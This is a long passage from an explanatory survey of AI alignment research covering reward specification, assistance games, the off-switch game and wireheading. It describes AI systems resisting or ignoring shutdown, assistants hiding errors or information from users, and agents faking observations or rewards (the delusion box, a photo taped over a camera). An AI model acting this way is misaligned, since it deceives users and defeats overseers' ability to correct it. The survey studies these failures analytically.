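One response is to have Alice write several proxies. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets designers write a reward for each environment, then combines these rewards as separate observations of one true reward. If one environment is a volcano, Alice has to think about lava. But combining the rewards this way assumes that her mistakes are independent. If she forgets about people's pets in every environment, each new proxy makes the robot more confident that running over a cat doesn't matter.

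Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a designer's errors are independent, and they suggest studying designers with systematic biases. They also warn that the method won't work well unless the prior gives weight to a reward function close to the true one. For instance, if a robot describes terrain by its colour, there may be no linear reward function that penalises lava without penalising other things.

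### Prompts and rules

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their method to the way listeners interpret language. Someone who hears that some of the apples are red usually concludes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. The listener, like Z, considers what the speaker could have said instead. *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) extends the idea from reward functions to natural language, since most people instruct AI systems in sentences rather than reward weights.

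More recent work uses language models for the interpretation. *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (2025) proposes inferring a reward function and unstated safety constraints from text demonstrations, and expressing the constraints in ordinary language.

*GIFT Test Time Reward Generalization from Human Intent* deals with objects that are new to the robot. The system has a language model infer the person's intent, then uses that intent to decide which objects count as similar. A paintbrush belongs with modelling clay if the intent is to pack art supplies, but with the easel and not the clay if the intent is to set aside painting supplies. This could help with the lava problem, where the proxy leaves the prior unchanged and the result depends on how good the prior is. A language model could supply a better prior because its training data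 includes a lot of text about lava.

Written rules need interpretation too. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a language model judges whether an AI system's response complies with a rule under a given interpretation strategy. The method also refines the rules using the cases that produce the most disagreement. This exposes ambiguity before a system acts on it. Someone still has to choose the strategy, and that choice is a normative assumption, like the likelihood in inverse reward design.

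### What a reward function can express

Inverse reward design assumes that Alice has a true reward function to find. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* supports this assumption. According to the hypothesis, every goal or purpose can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, tested the idea for *Markov* rewards, which depend only on the current step and not on what happened earlier. They considered three ways to define a task:

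- a set of acceptable policies
- a ranking of policies, which may leave some pairs unranked
- a ranking of trajectories, such as "reach the goal safely within thirty steps, or at least the halfway point within twenty".

They proved that for each definition there are tasks that no Markov reward captures.

For a small counterexample of the kind they give, suppose a cleaning robot alternates between Anna's kitchen and bathroom with a red cloth and a blue one. Anna wants it to use a different cloth in each room, but doesn't mind which goes where. Let K and B be the total discounted rewards from the kitchen and the bathroom, with a subscript for the cloth. Then

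(K_red + B_blue) + (K_blue + B_red) = (K_red + B_red) + (K_blue + B_blue)

The left side is the total value of the two acceptable policies, and the right side is the total value of the two unacceptable ones. Since the totals are equal, the acceptable policies can't both be better than the unacceptable ones. A reward function can express the task if the robot's state includes the cloth it used last, because the function can then penalise using the same cloth twice in a row.

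*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks* (2024) shows that a set of policies is the optimal set for some Markov reward if and only if it can be defined by listing the allowed actions in each state and permitting every combination of them. A Markov reward therefore cannot make playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy.

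Abel and colleagues also found an efficient algorithm that constructs a suitable reward or reports that none exists. They ran it on random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward, and this was more common when the policies in a set differed more from each other. Random sets may not resemble the goals people have, so these results don't show how often the problem arises in practice. They also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments without having one that works in all of them. This theorem matters more for inverse reward design, which assumes that one true reward applies both in training and afterwards.

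### The axioms behind a reward

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, start from preferences over histories instead of policies, and allow gambles between histories. They prove that a Markov reward represents such preferences exactly when five axioms hold. The first four are the axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern:

1. Completeness: for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
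2. Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
3. Independence: mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.
4. Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

These already give a utility u for whole histories, and one can define the reward of a step as the change in u that it causes. But that reward may depend on everything that has happened so far. The fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*, removes this dependence. In terms of u, it says that for any first step t and any two continuations A and B,

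u(t then A) − u(t then B) = γ(t) · (u(A) − u(B))

where γ(t) is between 0 and 1. The first step may shrink the difference between two continuations but can't reverse it. Utility then takes the familiar form u(t then h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h), with a discount that may vary from step to step. Anna's cloths violate the axiom, because blue in the bathroom is better after red in the kitchen and worse after blue.

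Safety limits can violate the independence axiom. Suppose Anna wants as much cleaning as possible, as long as the robot breaks no more than 0.1 glasses per evening on average. A fast method is worth 10 but breaks 0.2 glasses, and a slow one is worth 5 and breaks none, so she prefers the slow one. Now suppose a coin toss decides each evening whether the robot cleans at all. The fast method then averages 0.1 breakages and a value of 5, while the slow one averages a value of 2.5, so she prefers the fast one.

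Completeness is also doubtful. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a reward function can encode only goals without incomparable or incommensurable values. That excludes Anna's choice between her sister and her painting, which she can't settle even when ten pounds is added to one option. A reward with several numbers per step, instead of one, can express more goals. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that such rewards can characterise any set of deterministic policies, though Bowling and colleagues note that the extra expressiveness requires giving up at least one axiom.

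Reward functions can still be useful. Adding memory to the state fixes violations of the fifth axiom, and someone may decide on reflection that their preferences ought to satisfy the other four. But the theorem shows that a designer who writes any reward function assumes the preferences behind it satisfy all five.

### Specifications that leave something out

A designer may fail to write down a suitable reward function even when one exists. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares reward functions to contracts, which are routinely incomplete because covering everything is impossible or too expensive. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) ask how much harm an omission does if a robot keeps optimising the incomplete function.

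In their model, a person values L attributes of the world, but the proxy includes only J < L of them. The utility and the proxy each rise continuously with every attribute they include. Resources are limited, so feasible states s satisfy C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with every attribute. Each attribute k has a lowest possible value b_k.

Their example is a content recommendation system. Its designers care about the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community wellbeing, and the squares of these four quantities can sum to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. Suppose these two start at 1 each and the other two at 7 each.

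| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and wellbeing, each | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The system first makes things better, then worse than they were at the start. In their first theorem, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there. Otherwise the robot could lower an omitted attribute a little and use the freed resources to raise the proxy.

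The second theorem gives the condition under which this becomes disastrous. For any utility level u, however low, any incomplete proxy of this kind, and any omitted attribute, optimising the proxy eventually brings utility down to u or below if that attribute's minimum is low enough. This holds if and only if, for every u, the feasible states with utility of at least u form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad.

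Diminishing returns are usually enough to meet the condition. Suppose two attributes x and y can add up to at most 10, and the proxy is x. If utility is x + y, the robot can move any amount from y to x without lowering utility, so the condition fails. If utility is 2 − e⁻ˣ − e⁻ʸ, moving from (5, 5) to (15, −5) lowers utility from 1.99 to −146, and moving further to (20, −10) lowers it to about −22,000.

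Diminishing returns are plausible for most things people value. It is less clear that every omitted attribute competes with the proxy for resources or can fall so far. In the recommendation example, the loss stops at 14.1 because pushing diversity below zero would use resources instead of freeing them.

One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider is for the robot to keep every omitted attribute at its starting value. Any gain in a suitably written proxy is then a gain in utility. A cautious planner in Lavaland does something similar when it avoids terrain whose weight it doesn't know. But a robot can hardly hold many attributes constant if nobody has listed them.

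The other remedy is to keep changing the proxy so that it always includes the attributes that give the most utility per unit of resource. In the recommendation example, revenue gives 0.5 per unit at the start and diversity 0.07, so the original proxy is right at that point. When all four attributes reach 5, they all give 0.1, and the designers should stop the system. This works as long as the robot doesn't waste resources. If it might destroy diversity for a negligible gain in revenue, the only safe choice is to switch it off at once. People must also know what matters most to them at the moment and respond before the robot has made large changes, and the robot must not stop them from revising its instructions.

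## A person and a robot who share the person's reward

In the methods described so far, the person makes choices or writes a specification, and the robot interprets the result. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead treats the person and the robot as two players in one game who both receive the person's reward. Only the person knows the reward function, so she has a reason to teach it and the robot has a reason to learn it. Later papers usually call this setup an *assistance game*.

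The proposal responds to two faults in learning by passive observation. A robot that watches Anna make coffee and adopts her reward function will want coffee for itself, when it should want Anna to have some. Inverse reinforcement learning also assumes that Anna makes her coffee as efficiently as she can, but making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach. To teach well, Anna would explain the steps and show the robot where she keeps the spare coffee, and the robot might ask what a button does.

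### The rules and the hidden state

An assistance game has these parts:

- world states, which both players see
- a set of actions for the human and another for the robot
- transition probabilities, which depend on both players' actions
- a set of possible reward parameters θ
- a reward function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where a_H and a_R are the two actions
- a prior distribution over the starting state and θ, which both players know
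- a discount factor.

At the start, θ is drawn from the prior, and only the human sees it. At each step, both players see the state, act, see what the other did and receive the same reward. The best pair of policies has the highest expected total reward.

Planning for two players who know different things is usually extremely hard, because each has to allow for everything the other may have seen. General algorithms can take doubly exponential time. Here, though, the players' information differs only in θ, which never changes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to turn the game into a problem for one agent, an imaginary coordinator who sees everything except θ. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and the human a rule that lists an action for every possible θ. The human takes the action listed for her own θ, and the coordinator learns about θ from what she does.

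The coordinator faces a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), which is an MDP with a hidden part of the state. Its state is the pair (s, θ), so the number of states is the number of world states times the number of possible values of θ. Some optimal pair of policies therefore depends only on the current world state and the robot's current belief about θ. The reduction makes the problem exponentially easier, but it can still be very hard. With three human actions and ten possible values of θ, the coordinator has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 rules to choose from at each step.

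### Paperclips and staples

In the paper's example, a paperclip is worth t to Anna and a staple is worth 1 − t. The robot's prior for t is uniform between 0 and 1. Anna first makes two paperclips, one paperclip and one staple, or two staples. The robot sees what she made, then makes 90 paperclips, 50 of each, or 90 staples.

Suppose first that Anna maximises only the value of her own step. She makes two clips if t is above 0.5 and two staples if it is below. When the robot sees two clips, it infers that t is uniform between 0.5 and 1, with a mean of 0.75. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot acting alone after the lesson should maximise the reward for the mean of its belief. The robot therefore makes 90 clips, worth 67.5 on average, rather than 50 of each, which are always worth 50. Likewise, if Anna makes two staples, the robot makes 90 staples. If she makes one of each, which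 she would do only at t = 0.5, it makes 50 of each.

Anna can do better against this robot. If she makes two clips, the pair earns 2t + 90t = 92t. If she makes one of each, it earns 1 + 50 = 51. So she should make two clips only if

92t > 51, or t > 51/92 = 0.554

By symmetry, she should make two staples only if t is below 41/92, or about 0.446. Between the thresholds, she should make one of each. The robot has no reason to change its replies. After one of each, the mean of t is 0.5, so 50 of each are worth 50 and 90 clips are worth 45. After two clips, the mean is 0.777, so 90 clips are worth about 70, more than the 50 from making 50 of each.

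At t = 0.52, the three options compare as follows.

| Anna makes | Her step | The robot makes | Its step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two clips | 1.04 | 90 clips | 46.8 | 47.8 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.0 | 51.0 |
| Two staples | 0.96 | 90 staples | 43.2 | 44.2 |

Anna gives up 0.04 in reward on her own step to gain 3.2 on the robot's. The best demonstration of how to make office supplies is therefore not the best way to teach the robot. Choosing an action partly for what the robot will learn from it is called *pedagogic signalling*.

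Averaged over all values of t, signalling raises the pair's reward only slightly, from 69.00 to 69.27, because it changes Anna's action only when t is in the middle 11% of its range. But this is almost as good as the 69.28 they would earn if the robot knew t.

A reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that published the paper, asked whether the result depends on the two players having different actions. In this game it does, because if the robot had the same options as Anna, it could copy her, and the best action for her would also be the best for it. But the paper's experiment shows that a difference in circumstances can have the same effect as a difference in abilities.

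### Teaching on a grid

The experiment used a grid map. For the first half of each game, a simulated human steered the robot from the centre. For the second half, the robot started from a random square and acted alone. The reward depended on how close the robot was to each of 3 or 10 known points, and each point had a random weight between −1 and 1. The robot inferred the weights by maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning.

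One simulated human collected as much reward as possible during the demonstration. The other chose the route τ that maximised

φ(τ) · θ − η ‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

Here φ(τ) lists the features of the route, φ_θ lists the features that the true reward would lead to on average, and η is the weight she gives to teaching. Suppose there are two good places, worth 1 and 0.9 per step, and a robot with the true reward would spend five steps at each on average. Staying at the better place for ten steps earns 10 but puts the route's features a distance of √50 from φ_θ. Spending five steps there, one travelling and four at the second place earns 8.6 and reduces the distance to 1. With η at 0.1, the scores are 5 and 8.5, so she visits both. The robot then learns about the second place, which will matter if it starts nearer to that one.

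Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested both humans on 500 random rewards and compared them on three measures:

- the robot's regret
- the KL divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, between the routes that the true and inferred rewards lead to
- the distance between the true and inferred rewards.

The teacher did better on all three measures (F > 962 and p < 0.0001 each time). The differences were very unlikely to be due to chance, but these statistics don't measure how large they were. On the last two, the teacher's advantage was larger with 3 features than with 10.

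Another test varied how rational the robot expected the human to be. Teaching worked best when the robot expected a moderate amount of noise in the human's behaviour. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a demonstration, and one that expects perfect behaviour can't distinguish rewards that have the same best route.

The simulated teacher knew which algorithm the robot used, so the experiment shows that teaching helps when the teacher knows how the robot learns. The NeurIPS reviewer asked for real experiments to show that the approach works in practice.

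### What the person has to do

The most obvious objection is that people may not follow the convention the robot expects. The best pair of policies assumes that Anna and the robot agreed on a convention before she learned t, and several conventions can work. For example, they could agree that two staples mean "make clips". At t = 0.9 they would earn 81.2 this way, nearly as much as the 82.8 from the natural convention. But if only the robot follows the staple convention, Anna makes two clips, the robot makes 90 staples, and they earn 10.8.

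Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that nobody can program both players with a fixed policy, and leave the coordination problem to future work. They suggest the theory could still help train people as teachers, and expect experienced users to start teaching anyway. The survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) is more doubtful, noting that a person who wants to teach a robot optimally has to think about how the robot learns as well as the task, so a nearly optimal demonstration could be easier to give.

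In the paperclip game, Anna and the robot lose little if she doesn't teach. The robot's replies are the same whether she signals or only maximises the reward from her own step, so they still earn 69.00 on average. They lose much more if she makes one of each out of habit. The robot then takes t to be close to 0.5 and makes 50 of each, and at t = 0.9 they earn 51 instead of 82.8. An accurate model of what people do can prevent this, but building one brings back the problem of the unknown planner.

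### Rewards the robot has not considered

The robot must also start with a suitable set of possible rewards and prior over them. If the true θ has a prior probability of zero, its probability stays at zero whatever the person does.

Suppose Anna hates clutter, so each clip or staple is worth 0.8 less to her than it would be otherwise. None of the reward functions the robot considers accounts for clutter. All of Anna's options make two items, so if she maximises the reward from her own step, she chooses exactly as she would if clutter didn't bother her. The robot therefore can't learn about her dislike of clutter from her demonstrations, however many it sees. It will value 50 clips and 50 staples at 50, when they are worth 50 − 80 = −30 to her.

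One reply is to give the robot a larger set of rewards. If the set included a cost for clutter, the robot might ask about it. But the designers have to think of clutter first, as with lava in inverse reward design. A larger set also makes planning harder. If the robot must also learn Anna's biases, Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies.

### Deference and the off switch

A robot with a fixed objective has a reason to disable its off switch, because it can't achieve the objective when it is off. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the 2016 paper, proposes that machines should be uncertain about the true objective, which he expects to make them more deferential. He and his three co-authors on that paper studied the idea in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017).

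Russell sets out the model in slides from his 2019 talk to the Future of Life Institute. The robot can act, which is worth U to the person, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also wait and let her choose between the two. She knows U, but the robot doesn't. If she always chooses correctly, waiting is worth the average of max(U, 0). This is at least as much as the robot would get on average by acting, which is the average of U, or by switching itself off, which is 0. Russell states this result as a theorem that the robot has a positive incentive to let itself be switched off.

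The strength of the incentive depends on how unsure the robot is. Suppose U is 1 with probability p and −1 otherwise, and the person makes the wrong decision with probability e. Acting is worth 2p − 1 and waiting is worth p − e. The robot prefers waiting to acting only if 1 − p > e, meaning it is more likely to be wrong than the person is.

| Robot's probability that acting is good | Act | Wait, if she never errs | Wait, if she errs 5% of the time |
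|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

As the robot learns, it loses its reason to defer. That is defensible if the robot's estimate of its own accuracy is correct, since a robot that is right 99% of the time should not obey someone who is right 95% of the time. But people want an off switch mainly for cases where the robot is confident and wrong, and in those cases the robot will calculate that it should ignore the switch.

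The robot doesn't even have to be certain of the reward. In the clutter example, 50 of each are worth exactly 50 for every t that the robot considers possible, so it can know nothing about t and still be sure that switching it off would lose at least 50. If Anna reaches for the switch, the robot can only interpret this as a mistake.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, made a related objection, called *fully updated deference*, to Russell's research centre. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *Machine Alignment Monday 10/3/22* (2022) illustrates it with an AI that has learned to optimise people's preferences and that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in their favourite colour. Uncertainty about the colour would give the AI a reason to ask people about colours, but not to ask whether they want paperclips.

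So uncertainty protects people only if it covers the mistake the designers made. Designers could try to reserve some probability for rewards they haven't thought of, but until someone specifies what those rewards might be worth, the robot can't calculate whether to wait.

### When each player sees only part of the world

In the 2016 game, both players see the whole state of the world. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues drop this assumption in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024). They ask whether an assistant that wants exactly what the human wants would ever hide things from her. They define *observation interference* as an action that gives her less information than another available action with the same effects on the world and on the immediate reward.

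Sharing the reward removes one motive for hiding things. Suppose the assistant installs some software and succeeds half the time. The user can run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed, or do nothing, which is worth 0. Without a log, the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so she does nothing. With a log, she runs it only when the installation worked and gets 0.5 on average. The best assistant therefore turns on logging. The assistant that Lang and colleagues described was trying to win approval, so it learned to hide its errors. Emmons and colleagues prove that if both play optimally, an assistant that observes nothing the human can't see never needs to interfere with what the human observes.

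They also found three reasons to interfere:

- The assistant may know something that it can't say. Suppose it knows which versions of a program are compatible with the user's other software, but can only remove versions from the list she sees. It should remove the incompatible ones.
- It may want to learn her preferences. A user choosing between two similar computers reveals little, so the assistant may disguise one as a different type to find out which type she prefers.
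- She may make fewer mistakes with less information.

In the first case, the assistant no longer needs to interfere if it can send messages freely. Emmons and colleagues also prove a more general result, which defines interference by what the user can infer from the assistant's whole policy. For example, if she knows that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions, the shorter list tells her more than the full one would, so removing them doesn't count as interference. Under this definition, some optimal pair of user and assistant policies involves no interference, but this depends on the user knowing the assistant's policy.

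The disguised computer is harder to excuse, because the assistant gives her a false choice. The assistant wouldn't need to do this if she could state her preferences, or if she were willing to signal them by choosing a computer she likes less. Emmons and colleagues consider such signalling implausible, although the optimal human does this in the paperclip game.

The last case uses noisy rationality with β = 1. A command has two options, one worth 0 and the other worth either 1 or 7 with equal probability. A short summary identifies the better option, and a long manual also gives its value. With the summary, the user expects the better option to be worth 4, picks it 98% of the time and gets 3.93 on average. With the manual, she picks it 73% of the time when it is worth 1 and 99.9% of the time when it is worth 7, and gets 3.86 on average. The assistant should therefore withhold the manual.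 This result depends on a questionable feature of the formula, which is that people often choose wrongly when the difference is small, even if they know for certain which option is better.

In a simulation of the trade-off, with 30,000 trials per setting, a user picks one of five products. Each product is worth the sum of two numbers between 0 and 1, and the user sees only one of them. The assistant sees the other number for two of the products, and can hide any of the five. The expected payoffs for the two most extreme users follow from this set-up.

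| Products hidden | User who picks at random | User who always picks the best she can see |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.35 |
| 4 | 1.21 | 1.21 |

Hiding four products means choosing for the user. The simulation showed the same pattern. The assistant should choose for the user when her own choices are nearly random, and hide fewer products as she becomes more reliable. It should also hide more when it has more information of its own. An assistant that underestimated her reliability would hide too many products, and she might never find out that it had.

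*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) makes a similar point from economics. Even an agent with the same incentives as the person it works for can act against that person's wishes if the two have different information. LaCroix adds that AI systems usually affect several people with conflicting values. An assistance game has one human and one reward function, so someone has to decide how to combine what Anna and her flatmate want before they can share a robot.

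### Houses in Minecraft

For years, researchers solved assistance games only in small worlds with about ten possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built an assistance game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A human and an assistant build a house in a version of Minecraft, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, and only the human can see the plan. Each correct change to a block adds 1 to their shared reward, and each incorrect change subtracts 1.

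An assistant trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, learned to build almost nothing because most of its guesses about the plan early in training were wrong. Rewarding it only for its own blocks helped slightly, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that such an assistant might stop the human from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

Their algorithm separates working out the house's plan from choosing actions. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the human will do next. The assistant uses these predictions to simulate possible sequences of actions, much as the game-playing program AlphaZero does in chess. With the same simulated human, the best PPO assistant built 7% of the house and the new assistant built 27%.

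The assistant also needs a model of the human to train with. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models, using 18 recordings of five people. After five minutes, models trained to maximise reward, including one based on noisy rationality, had finished at least 96% of the house, while real people had finished 42%. Assistants trained with these models did worst when paired with the other models. The best assistants were trained with models that combined imitation of people with some planning.

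The table compares the final assistant with other assistants. The first three columns of figures come from games with a simulated human, and the ratings come from 16 real participants.

| Assistant | House completed | Human's actions | Built by assistant | Helpfulness, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – | – |
| Predicts the human's next action | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% | – |
| Also trained to imitate an expert assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% | 1.7 |
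| Trained in the assistance game | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% | 3.1 |
| Human expert | – | – | – | 4.0 |

Participants also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistance-game assistant than alone. They were impressed that it learned from corrections. When someone broke one or two wrong blocks, it broke the others. Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare it with RLHF, which they found hard to apply here because a single move is difficult to judge in isolation.

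These results are good evidence that computers can handle assistance games with enormous numbers of goals, but they don't address the objection about rewards the robot hasn't considered. Every participant had a house plan to follow, all the plans came from the same dataset, and the reward was a count of blocks, so the right goal was always of a kind the assistant had trained on.

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chatbots in the same way. One language model would play a user with a task, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed it. The assistant would have an incentive to ask questions, and less incentive to fool the user, because the judge would be given the real task. But the judge's standards would serve as the reward function and the list of tasks as the prior, so someone would still have to get both right.

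### Faster solutions and their limits

Two papers from 2026 study what robots can compute. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) starts from the finding that in an optimal pair the human acts partly to inform the robot, and the robot interprets her actions with this in mind. Computing both policies together is still too slow for a robot to do while helping someone. The paper therefore limits how far ahead the players plan and how many rounds of reasoning about each other's expectations they go through. This gives exact solutions for a class of games in which one step can resolve the robot's uncertainty. One round is also enough in the paperclip game, because the robot's replies stay the same after Anna starts to signal.

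*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) considers a human and an assistant who play repeatedly and both learn as they go. It gives efficient algorithms that in the long run earn at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. In the paperclip game, the guarantee is 63% of 69.27, or about 43.8. The pair would average more, 51.5, if the robot ignored Anna and always made 50 of each.

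## Stating a utility function in a world model that changes

In the original assistance game, both players see the state of the world, and the reward function takes that state as input. A real machine receives only observations, such as camera images, and must build its own model of what causes them. Its designers therefore have to decide whether its utility function should take as input the observations or something in the model.

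### Rewarding what the camera shows

Suppose a robot gets a utility of 1 when its camera shows clean dishes in Anna's kitchen and 0 otherwise. Washing up works 90% of the time. Taping a photograph of clean dishes over the lens works every time, so the robot chooses the photograph.

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, study this problem with an imaginary device that they call the *delusion box*. Observations pass through the box on their way to the agent. As part of each action, the agent can give the box a program d, and it then receives

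o = d(oₑ)

where oₑ is the observation that the environment sent. They ask which of four idealised agents, all variants of AIXI, would use the box.

| Agent | What gives it utility | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | A reward contained in the observation | Sets the reward to its maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that satisfy a goal, the sooner the better | Produces the shortest sequence that satisfies the goal |
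| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Produces a sequence that is easy to predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | Observations that rule out many possible environments | Avoids using it constantly, because it would learn less |

The reinforcement-learning agent doesn't need to be certain that the box exists. Let p be the probability it gives to this, and r̄ the average reward it expects without using the box, on a scale from 0 to 1. Using the box is worth at least p. Not using it is worth at most p · r̄ + (1 − p), because even in a world without a box the reward can't exceed 1. The agent will therefore use the box by the time that

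p > p · r̄ + 1 − p, or p > 1 / (2 − r̄)

This threshold is 67% if honest work earns 0.5 on average, and 91% if it earns 0.9. Ring and Orseau present these results as arguments rather than complete proofs.

An agent that has fixed its own reward at the maximum may still act in the world. Ring and Orseau also consider an environment that can rewrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, the best reinforcement-learning agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive, because its reward stays at the maximum as long as its code stays intact.

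### Learning a model first

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, starts with the example of his dogs, which he can't see but believes are resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy. He bases this belief on his mental model of the house, and because he cares about the dogs, he wants to avoid delusions that would make the model wrong. He proposes that machines should also compute utility from a model, in two steps.

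The agent first finds the model q that best explains its history h of actions and observations:

λ(h) = argmax_q P(h | q) · 2^(−|q|)

Here |q| is the length of the model's description, so the second factor is a simplicity prior. The agent then averages utility over the hidden states z that the model might have gone through:

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z)

In the kitchen, z includes whether the dishes are clean.

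| Robot's action | Chance that the camera shows clean dishes | Chance that the dishes are clean |
|---|---|---|
| Wash up | 90% | 90% |
| Tape a photograph over the lens | 100% | 0% |

A robot that maximises the middle column tapes a photograph of clean dishes over its camera lens, while one that maximises the last column washes the dishes. The history has to include the robot's own actions, because an image of clean dishes means something different after the robot has covered the lens. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) adds that the utility function must depend on the entire history because the world model does.

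In one of Hibbard's two examples, the agent directly observes a true-or-false variable in the environment, unless it chooses to replace its observations. The variable takes a new random value every fourth step and stays the same in between. The agent gets 1 for each step on which it predicted the value correctly. If it keeps observing, it is right on three steps out of four and half the time on the other, for an average of (3 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.875. If it permanently replaces its observations, it averages 0.5, so it has a reason to keep observing the variable.

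That reason is limited, because the agent needs to look only once every four steps, just after the value changes. Hibbard notes that in a deterministic environment, an agent with an accurate model gains nothing from further observation. He also acknowledges that his case rests on examples rather than a proof for a broad class of agents.

### What the specification takes for granted

The designers must write the utility function before the agent has learned its model, so they can't refer to the model's variables directly. Hibbard has them write a specification instead, which the agent later matches to some structure in the learned model. His example is a function that gives 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. The designers could specify John Smith by his name and address, a physical description, photographs and recordings.

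The method assumes facts about the environment, such as that it contains John Smith. If nothing in the model matches the specification, the agent fails or keeps searching. The specification could also match several things. Hibbard accepts that the method can't work in an environment the designers know nothing about, but he expects them to know enough about the physical world.

He assumes that algorithms for the matching exist and doesn't discuss how they work, which leaves out much of the difficulty. The robot's model contains both the dishes and the camera image, which agreed throughout its training. If the algorithm matches "clean dishes" to the image, the robot will still tape up the photograph. The model must also be accurate. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of a man who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and may shoot himself trying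 to dry his hair.

Hibbard also proves that, under some conditions, an agent will not choose to rewrite its utility function. One condition is that the environment can't read or alter the agent's program. The agent judges every change by its current function, so it sees no gain in adopting another. But even an unchanged function can stop working if the agent replaces the model that the function refers to.

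### Ontological crises

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (De Blanc, 2011) describes an agent whose designers taught it classical physics and told it to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. They defined temperature by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, and its model may no longer include them. De Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis*. The agent can't plan until it has translated its utility function into the new ontology.

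A utility function defined over observations would avoid the ontological crisis, because observations keep the same form when the model changes. De Blanc rejects this option because designers care about what happens in the world, and an agent may manipulate any signal used as a proxy for it.

His own method applies to models with a finite number of states. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ gives the probabilities of the next state, and a matrix A gives the probabilities of each observation. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one. The method looks for a map φ that turns each new state into a probability distribution over old states, and a map φ⁻¹ in the other direction, which need not be an exact inverse. They should make

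φ⁻¹ T₀ˣ φ ≈ T₁ˣ and A₀ φ ≈ A₁

and the same should hold with the two models exchanged. Reading the first condition from right to left, the agent translates a new state into old terms, predicts the effect of the action there, and translates the result back. This should give nearly the same prediction as the new model. A program starts from random maps and adjusts them step by step to reduce the total KL divergence between the two sets of predictions.

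De Blanc tests this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right end. It can move left or right, and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. The table shows the best map from ten runs of the program. The last column shows the result of applying the same map to a different utility function, which gives the four old cells values of 0, 1, 2 and 3 from left to right.

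| New cell | Corresponding old cell | Utility, if only the right end counts | Utility, if old cells were worth 0 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 (50.3%) or 3 (49.6%) | 0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The agent still goes to the right end, as hoped, but the match between the models isn't exact. In the new model, moving right from cell 3 always leads to cell 4. If the agent makes the same prediction through the old model, it gives cell 4 a probability of only 0.503 × 0.715 = 36% and cell 5 a probability of 50%.

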